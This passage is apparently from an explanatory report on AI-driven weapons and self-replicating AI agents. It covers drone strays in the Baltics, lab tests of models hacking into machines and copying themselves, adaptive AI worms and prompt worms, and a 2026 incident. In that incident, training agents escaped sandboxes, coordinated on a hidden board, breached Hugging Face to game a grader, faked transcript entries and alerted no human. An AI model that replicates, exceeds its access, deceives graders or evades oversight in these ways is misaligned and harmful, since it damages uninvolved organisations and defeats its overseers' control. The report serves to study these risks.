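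It is less clear how much the autonomy contributed to the deaths. According to Kramer, human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software only had to choose what to hit there. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. Nothing suggests that the software mistook the building or the student for a propane tank. The crash seems to have been a flying error that a human pilot could also have made, though a pilot might have seen the building or broken off the attack.

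The operators had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, where an explosion among the propane tanks could have killed more people than the crash did. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these tests at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. So the attack strayed a short distance from what its operators intended, and much of the danger to civilians came from their choice of target.

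### Drones that strayed into countries not at war

That petrol station was in a country under attack, but other military drones have come down in countries that are not fighting.

In August 2025 a drone crashed and exploded in a field in southern Estonia. Estonia's security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had pushed off course. The following month about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night. Polish and allied aircraft shot down some of them, Warsaw's main airport closed for several hours, and a house in the village of Wyryki lost much of its roof. A Polish minister later said a missile from one of the defending jets had probably caused the damage to the house. Russia denied aiming at Poland, but several European governments thought the incursion was deliberate, which would mean the drones had not strayed.

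The problem grew in 2026, when Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. In late March, Ukrainian drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes one that crashed near Varėna in Lithuania, one that exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia, and one that hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Nobody was hurt at Auvere and the plant's output did not fall. A few days later, a Ukrainian drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026).

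These drones fly to targets that people program in advance, and many rely on satellite navigation. Russia jams the satellite signals, which leaves a drone without a reliable position, and also sends false signals, which can steer it the wrong way. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and over that distance a heading error of three degrees puts a drone about 52 kilometres off course. The Auvere power station is less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, one of the ports under attack.

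Officials disagree about how much of this Russia intends. A Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman apologised for the incidents and said that Russia "continues to redirect" the drones into the Baltic states, according to Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*. Military Times found it unclear whether Russia was steering drones across the border or merely protecting its ports. Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* reports that Moscow accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, also listed human and technical errors in setting the routes among the possible causes. In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), he said that nothing in the surviving drone parts had contradicted Ukraine's statement that it did not deliberately route drones through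 Estonia.

The physical damage has been small, and these reports mention no deaths in the Baltic states or Finland. The disruption has been much greater. In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site at Rēzekne in Latvia. According to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, the quarrel that followed turned existing tensions in the governing coalition into a crisis, and Prime Minister Evika Siliņa announced her resignation. During an alert later that month, Latvian trains stopped, shops closed and schools broke off national exams. A few days earlier, Helsinki's airport had suspended traffic for three hours because of suspected drones, but the Finnish military never found any. As with the mines in the Strait of Hormuz, people faced disruption because they did not know where the weapons were.

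Governments have become quicker to shoot. In March the drone over Latvia appeared on radar about ten minutes before it hit the ground. On 19 May a Romanian jet on NATO duty destroyed a drone over Estonia roughly a quarter of an hour after it crossed the border, the first shot down there. Romanian F-16s shot down three drones over Romania between 24 and 26 July, without casualties or damage, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute. But defenders cannot always tell whether they need to fire. On 1 September a drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva, then turned back to Russia without crossing the border. Half an hour later another drone entered Estonia and left again, according to *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026). The incursions continued into the winter, with at least four drones over the Baltic states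 in one night in November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

Investigators have not reported that software selected a target in any of these cases. The drone at Auvere apparently hit the chimney because it was in the way. People had chosen the targets before launch, so these were not autonomous attacks by the ICRC's definition. But these weapons resembled autonomous ones in that nobody managed to bring them back once they had strayed.

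More autonomy could make drones less likely to stray but more dangerous when they do. A drone that navigates by comparing its camera image with stored pictures of the terrain, as the one in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did, does not depend on satellite signals and should be harder to push off course. Drones that stray today usually fall in a field or a lake, but one with software that searches for fuel tanks might find some at Rēzekne, in Latvia, as easily as at Ust-Luga, in Russia.

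### Does any fielded weapon learn after launch?

Nobody has publicly documented a weapon in service that changes its own targeting through learning after launch. The Patriot followed criteria that people had programmed, and the Lohatla gun broke. The software reported in Libya and near Chasiv Yar may have recognised targets, but it was not reported to have rewritten itself. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, called the Zaporizhzhia drone a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects, which makes it a frozen system. Even frozen autonomous weapons were not in widespread use in November 2026, according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

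One practical reason to expect this is that a one-way drone destroys itself along with anything it has learned, and without a radio link it cannot pass that learning to other drones. Learning during use would be more useful in a weapon that returns to base, or in a sentry gun that stays in place for months.

Retraining between missions suits disposable drones much better, and companies appear to be preparing for it on a large scale. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, reports that Enabled Intelligence, a start-up in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI. The footage shows vehicles and activity on the ground in different weather and terrain, and the company labels it for defence contractors to use in developing automatic target recognition. Reuters reported in December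 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield video since 2022.

These collections show that data for retraining exists, but not how often any army loads new weights into its drones or how it tests those weights first.

Captured drones might eventually provide better evidence. If investigators recovered several from the same batch and found identical weights in their memories, that would suggest the drones had not learned in flight. Different weights would be harder to interpret, since the manufacturer might have installed different versions. The unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia may have allowed this comparison, but no published account mentions anyone making it.

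### Failures without a failure rate

These cases show that weapons fail in the ways engineers worry about, through misclassification, broken parts, lost navigation and too little time for a crew to react, but they don't show how often. Of the weapons that selected their own targets, only the Patriot has figures for both use and failures, and the 41,000 sorties include many flights that never came near a battery. Nobody outside the Russian military knows how many autonomous drones flew at Zaporizhzhia, how many hit their intended targets, or how many hit something else.

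The surviving evidence is also a biased sample. The two drones that reporters examined were intact because they had failed to explode, and a drone that explodes destroys most of what investigators would want to see. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. People who know what happened often have a reason to deny it, exaggerate it or blame the enemy.

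It is possible to estimate roughly how often drones stray into other countries, because the countries they reach have radar and a free press. In late March 2026 Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that Ukraine had attacked Russia's ports on the Gulf of Finland in recent weeks with apparently more than 2,500 drones (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ prints the number with an extra digit). By then at least four Ukrainian drones had come down in Finland and the Baltic states, or about one in 600. That rate comes from one campaign under heavy jamming and would not apply to another war.

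By December, Herem had counted 39 drone entries into Estonia on 12 days, and six drones that fell there. He could not say how many had flown past. Wreckage turned up near Aakre, in southern Estonia, on 24 August. The authorities still do not know when that drone crossed the border, so there may be others still undiscovered.

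## Laboratory tests of AI systems that copy themselves

Researchers who study software agents can repeat a test under nearly the same conditions, which nobody can do with a drone attack. They put an agent in a sandbox, give it the same task dozens of times and count how often a working copy appears on another machine.

The experiments test capability, which is whether an agent can copy itself when told to, and propensity, which is whether it does so without being asked. An agent that can copy itself but never tries to on its own is mainly dangerous if someone wants to use it to release a worm, while one that does try could escape the control of people who meant no harm. Most of the experiments, including those with the most striking numbers, test capability.

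### Early tests of capability

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two AI systems to replicate themselves and did not intervene. According to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), one made a working copy in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The group then tested 32 systems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of them succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

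The agents had to plan the steps themselves, install missing software and start a copy that could answer a greeting. But the researchers had given them valid login details for the second machine, a virtual one on the same server. The tests therefore showed that an agent could copy itself to a computer it had been given access to, but not whether it could gain such access on its own.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested a wider range of skills, but tested them separately. It listed four things an agent would have to do to replicate across the internet: get its weights out of a controlled environment, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and stay there without coming back under human control. It then tested seven leading models on the necessary skills, using 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model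 had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeded on only 7% of its tries would meet it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). All the models failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that lasted.

UK AISI concluded that a model probably cannot replicate if it cannot do one of the necessary tasks, and that even a model that can do them all might fail to string them together. If a job has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole job works only 12% of the time. The scores may also have understated what the models could do, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

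### Breaking in and then copying

Palisade's May 2026 study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, appears to be the first in which a model had to break into a machine before copying itself onto it.

Each run used two virtual machines, one running the agent and the other running a small website in which the researchers had planted a single security weakness. The weakness was of a common type and easy to exploit, the site had no defenses, and an intruder could find the login details for the whole machine inside it. The agent received the target's address and instructions to break in, take the login details and install a full copy of the model and its harness. It had to find the weakness and choose its own methods. Palisade counted a run as a success only if the model on the second machine answered requests.

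| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 | 81% | 72% |
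| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Anyone can download the Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number at the end of each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of weights. Three other models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B) never produced a working copy.

Palisade's main figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The rate that excludes refusals is closer to what someone trying to build a worm would get, since they could reword the request until the model complied or retrain an open model to stop refusing. The rate across all runs is closer to how the models behaved as their developers released them. Both rates come from small samples. Sixteen successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%, so Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 may not be as evenly matched as they look. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, over nine months,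 is much too large to be due to chance.

That rise came from better system administration, such as moving a very large file, installing software and fixing errors, rather than from better hacking. All three Opus releases broke into the target in nearly every run, but Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 of its 36 runs, and only two of the copies ever answered. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36. The planted weaknesses were probably also too easy to separate good hackers from mediocre ones.

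The agent running on the Opus models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying itself, because Anthropic keeps the Opus weights on its own servers. The second generation would have been this weaker model, which managed the same task in only 19% of its runs. Palisade included the Opus models to estimate what open models might do once they catch up, so the 81% success rate makes more sense as a forecast than as a rate of self-replication.

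Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. It saved the state of machines that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over, then let the copies on them attack new targets with different weaknesses. Excluding refusals, second-generation copies succeeded in 9% of runs and third-generation copies in 6%. Multiplying these rates by the 19% for the first step gives this model roughly a one in 1,000 chance of completing three hops in a row.

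The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three hops. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, gave the agent on the first machine a single prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same on the third machine, and the next copy did so on the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade stopped it while the last copy was still able to continue. One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. If each hop succeeded a third of the time, as attempts on the first target did, about one attempt in 27 would reach the fourth machine.

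### A worm that plans its own attacks

A month later, a group based mainly at the University of Toronto published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test on a whole network. The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as an unpatched program or a default password. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of their worm and left it alone for seven days.

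On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses. Of the network's 33 machines, it took full control of 23.1 (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses, not by the 33 machines. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations. The worm took about five days to reach half the network.

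Unlike the worms of 2017, the Toronto worm worked out an attack for each machine it reached. To check that it was not just repeating what its model memorised in training, the researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after that training ended. The worm could look up public descriptions of the flaws, and it took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

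The worm gained control in 44% of single attempts, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. It made up for these failures through repeated attempts, since another copy could try a different approach after one stopped trying to take over a machine. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time, though some machines were much harder to take over than others.

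The model was an ordinary free one from 2025 that runs on a single GPU. Much of the worm's ability came from its harness, which Guan and colleagues had designed to compensate for the model's weaknesses. The harness broke the work into stages, discarded plans that had already failed, supplied guidance on particular kinds of security flaw and shared stolen passwords among the copies. It also included ready-made tools for installing a new copy, because the model kept making errors without them. With those tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. Palisade used general-purpose harnesses and got lower rates from larger models. A criminal who downloaded the same model would still have to build a similar harness, because the Toronto researchers have not released theirs.

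Most of the copies were also incomplete. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs, and copies on the other machines sent their queries to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, even those five machines used GPUs from a pool the researchers provided, because there was not enough hardware to give each simulated network its own. The worm did not install its own model in that experiment, but in a separate test it installed a working one in 22 of 32 attempts.

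The worm could spread easily because the network had no antivirus software or active defenders, and every machine could reach every other. Many companies instead divide their networks into segments. In their answers to questions about the work, Guan and colleagues call this setup a worst case and expect even basic segmentation to limit the worm substantially. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left traces that monitoring software could look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

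Five days is slow for a worm, but this one had to run its model hundreds of times for each target. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, and then levelled off as only the machines that were harder to infect remained. Nobody was removing copies, so a reproduction number can't be calculated from these runs.

On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt without being instructed to, sometimes to get round security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on any barrier the worm could reach. They enforced the limits of the sandbox from outside the virtual machines, and they inspected the machines directly instead of trusting the worm's logs.

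### Prompts that copy themselves

A prompt can spread between agents even when no model copies itself. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a worm consisting of text in an email and named after Robert Morris's 1988 worm. An AI email assistant stored the email, retrieved it later while drafting a reply and copied the text into that reply, which carried it to the next person's assistant. ClawWorm, from 2026, spread similarly among agents built on OpenClaw. A message could lead an agent to save the worm in its own settings and pass it on to other agents.

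Previously, researchers had to write worm attacks by hand for one product at a time. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an automated search for places where different agent harnesses let in outside text, together with prompts designed to survive when an agent summarises what it has read. This removes one obstacle to spreading between products.

These tests measure how easily an outsider can steer an assistant, so they don't fit well under either capability or propensity. They are not evidence that a model could install itself on a new machine, or that it would try to.

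### Copying without an instruction to copy

The largest test of whether AI agents tend to copy themselves comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary maintenance jobs on a cluster, a group of computers that can run many copies of the same program. None of the instructions mentioned replication. The paper counts 21 models, but three of them appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off. Each of the 21 entries had ten trials per job.

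In the first job, the agent was a service with too many requests to handle, and it had to take "appropriate measures" to restore normal response times. The usual remedy is to start more copies. The researchers expected the agent to end up with at least three and tested whether it would stop there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 never went beyond three, while Qwen-2.5-72B did so in every trial.

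In the second job, the agent's "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available, but the cluster was short of resources and an automatic process was shutting down the agent's copies one after another. Claude Sonnet 4, which had shown restraint in the first job, made more copies than necessary in 90% of trials. Eleven of the 21 entries made too many copies in at least three trials out of ten, which seems to be the basis for the finding that more than half the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

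To complete the job, an agent had to set up a separate group of at least three copies that the shutdown process would not touch. The researchers called this an escape, but it was also the most direct way to obey the instruction. The experiment cannot show whether an agent was trying to survive or to keep a service running, because it would do the same thing in both cases. Either way, the result is bad for the cluster's owner, because the agent took more resources when there were too few. The hospital billing agent failed in the same way when it copied itself to a partner's servers because somebody had told it to stay online.

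A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, because some agents made copies despite an explicit prohibition. Zhang and colleagues repeated the first job with four models and told them that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies altogether. OpenAI's o4-mini still made them in two trials out of ten, Qwen3-32B in nine, and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. (The paper's text describes both Claude models as complying perfectly, but its table of results does not support this for Sonnet 4.) However, the instructions still required the agent to fix the overload while ruling out the obvious way to do it.

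The researchers then added a threat to shut down and replace any agent that failed. They conclude that the threat made o4-mini more likely to break the rule, but it made copies in three trials instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

All of this happened inside a single cluster, where the agents did not have to break into anything and an administrator could presumably delete every copy. Copies of the Claude and OpenAI agents contained no model weights and would have stopped working if the company providing the model had cut off access.

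In other tests, AI systems have tried to leave the machines they were running on. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself to another machine. Palisade cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model sent out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

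These rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the scenario. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review of the evidence, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues note that the behaviour in Greenblatt's experiment became much rarer when the model was not told explicitly about the threat to its values. They consider role-play a viable alternative explanation. They also cite a warning by Summerfield and colleagues that research on AI "scheming" could repeat the mistakes of the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much human-like reasoning into the animals' behaviour.

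UK AISI had not seen any model spontaneously attempt to replicate itself in its tests by the end of 2025, according to Palisade, although the success rate on replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. The lack of spontaneous attempts is limited reassurance, because a person who wants to release a worm can instruct a model to copy itself.

### Are large models too big to copy?

Some security experts think large models are impractical to copy. The weights that Palisade's agents moved filled about 119 gigabytes, which take 16 minutes to send even over a gigabit link. A transfer of that size should attract attention, and the receiving machine needs a powerful GPU.

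The 2026 studies resolve part of this objection. The best open model in Palisade's test was the smallest, and it ran on a single GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. In some runs, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the infected machine. Many companies download models from there every day, so the traffic would look normal. In the Toronto design, most machines never hold a model.

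None of the 2026 tests had an agent take a developer's closed weights out of the company, so the experts' view still has some merit for the largest models.

Detection is harder to judge, because neither Palisade nor the Toronto group put a defender on the network to test how long a copy would survive. Each hop in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, which Palisade contrasts with the median of ten days that companies take to notice an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant. But many of those intruders were presumably trying to hide, while an agent that moves 119 gigabytes and starts up a GPU is fairly conspicuous.

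The scarcity of suitable targets may matter more than size or detection. Palisade told its agents where the vulnerable machine was, and every machine on the Toronto network was vulnerable. On the internet, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines itself, and it could install a full copy only on one with a suitable GPU. Palisade considers this the most likely bottleneck but did not test it. If only one in 1,000 of the machines an agent tried were both vulnerable and powerful enough, a 33% success rate would fall to about one copy per 3,000 attempts, and the reproduction number would also fall by a factor of 1,000.

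Newer tests have weakened some older objections. Palisade's agents had to break into the machines they copied themselves to, whereas Pan's had permission to use the second machine. Palisade's agents also carried out the break-in and the copying in one run, while RepliBench tested skills separately. The identity check that every model failed in RepliBench is an obstacle for an agent that rents computers, but an agent that steals them doesn't need a bank account. RepliBench's question about persistence remains open, because Palisade ended its chain after less than three hours and nobody tried to remove the Toronto worm during its week-long run.

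Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Palisade, Anthropic first reclassified replication as a checkpoint, then in 2026 removed it from the capabilities that trigger the company's third level of safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

### A rating based on older systems

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They judged most of the properties "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative".

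The raters labelled the ability to replicate "speculative" because their rules assign that label when the evidence is evenly split. They rated only two studies of replication, and counted Pan's 2025 study as weak evidence for the ability and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. They did not find either study's methods insufficient, and more generous scoring would have resulted in "weakly plausible".

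The two studies also probably don't contradict each other. Pan tested whether an agent could install itself on a machine provided for it, while RepliBench tested whether an agent had all the skills to obtain money, get its weights out, spread and survive. A model could easily pass Pan's test and fail RepliBench, as the models of early 2025 probably would have.

The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, and the review acknowledges that the systems it assessed were already a generation behind. It includes neither the Palisade study nor the Toronto worm. If both received the same marks as Pan's study, three studies would count in favour and one, RepliBench, against, and the rating would rise to "weakly plausible". It could not rise further, because the top rating requires that no study count against, and RepliBench would still do so however old its models became. A regulator using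 the scheme would need a way to exclude outdated negative results.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous abilities could get higher marks for realism, because the most realistic test of a worm would be to release it on networks without their owners' consent. Evidence that realistic has to come from accidents and attacks, and some occurred in 2026.

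## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In the laboratory tests, agents broke into machines that researchers had set up for the purpose. In 2026, agents also broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in any test, without anyone at the AI companies intending it. Most of the public record comes from those companies, so it is unusually detailed about the agents' actions but difficult for outsiders to check.

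### A message board that nobody planned

OpenAI trains and tests many copies of a model at once, each in its own sandbox. The copies should not communicate with one another during most tasks, and OpenAI blocks internet access for many tasks. The copies still need software, so OpenAI let them download it from a shared internal server. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the Hugging Face incident to that server.

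On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the software server and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking for it. From 13 May other agents found notes like this and added their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

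By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, partly thanks to tips from the message board. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

A month later, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Security staff then discovered an unauthorised account with lasting access, took the server offline, blocked the flaw and withdrew the shared login. The rebuilt server started with an empty message board, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

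OpenAI employees had therefore come across the board at least twice before July. According to the company, the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. They repaired a faulty server, which was a sensible response to an ordinary security problem. But the research model behind most of the later attack had been training while the board existed, and repairing the server did not address the model's behavior. OpenAI's later analysis of one of the model's training runs found that it probed its surroundings more and more as training went on, and that this sometimes earned it a reward.

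### From the test to Hugging Face

Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are in UTC), agents regained internet access through a different flaw. By that evening they had started a new message board on the rebuilt server.

ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program using one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Hugging Face's library of models and datasets seemed a likely place to find material about the test. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and in the afternoon another agent made a server run its commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

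Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, by OpenAI's count. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal network and staff messaging. They launched much of the attack from an application they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files on another online service in the account of someone whose login had leaked.

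OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents ran on each of two models, although some commentary refers to only two rogue agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

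The attack slowed at around 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

### Cheating on a test

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

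Within hours of starting the board, agents worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags on the first night and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the check worked.

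The board let agents run experiments that would have been useless to an agent working alone. An agent never observes its own grading, because its run ends when it submits its answer. But an agent that had nearly used up its computing budget could now submit an answer and leave behind a script that reported to the others. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments. Some recruiters pressured agents that hesitated. One agent with a large budget left wrote that its own prospects were probably near zero already, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Crawley and Tanaka's model of collaborating agents assumes that a larger group can do more in this way, but nobody has measured how much the group's size helped here.

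In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, many agents noted that Hugging Face lay outside their task, and a few refused to take part for that reason. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another told it not to because that would be social engineering, and the first complied. Such objections seldom lasted, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already on the board and stayed active during the attack joined in. One paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

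No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did, and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for a way.

### Eight days to notice the attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that its systems had been broken into. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's staff traced an alert about unusual activity on the software server to the ExploitGym runs. By that evening, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

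Responders began stopping the runs within six hours of the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken those credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

When the alert came, the agents had been online without permission for 11 days, and eight days had passed since the first intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, because they ran on its computers, but it did not know that it needed to. Even after the alert, the shutdown took time. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but found one more version on 29 July.

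Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe an agent copying its model's weights to another machine. The agents did not need to, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. But agents could pass on their work, so deleting an agent is not enough if later agents can read what it left behind. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access.

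OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident in detail, so it does not show how well the system would catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

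Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion from a test it had not agreed to host. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### What the outside investigators could check

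OpenAI's account and the outside investigation agree on the order of events, the two models involved and the agents' goal of cheating on the test. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two inquiries were fully separate, because OpenAI supplied the data for both. Wijk and colleagues also relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

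OpenAI's technical report mostly presents the attack as an attempt to steal answers. But Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that took part during the busiest hour. They found that about 60% mainly wanted information about the grader, while about 30% wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two aims often overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check the classification closely.

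The investigators also found that agents had faked entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The agents expected a grader to read the transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. All the faked entries the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated grader rather than human readers.

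OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI missed some cases. The difference matters because the transcripts are the main evidence for what the agents did and why.

The investigators had limited access. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, which left out the first message boards and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate or how OpenAI had handled the warnings. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI says it has made unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could also remove non-public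 information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the removals did not affect anything important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used OpenAI's models to analyse them. They took no payment, but their free access to the models was worth about $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of this analysis. In one case it summarised an agent's plainly deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

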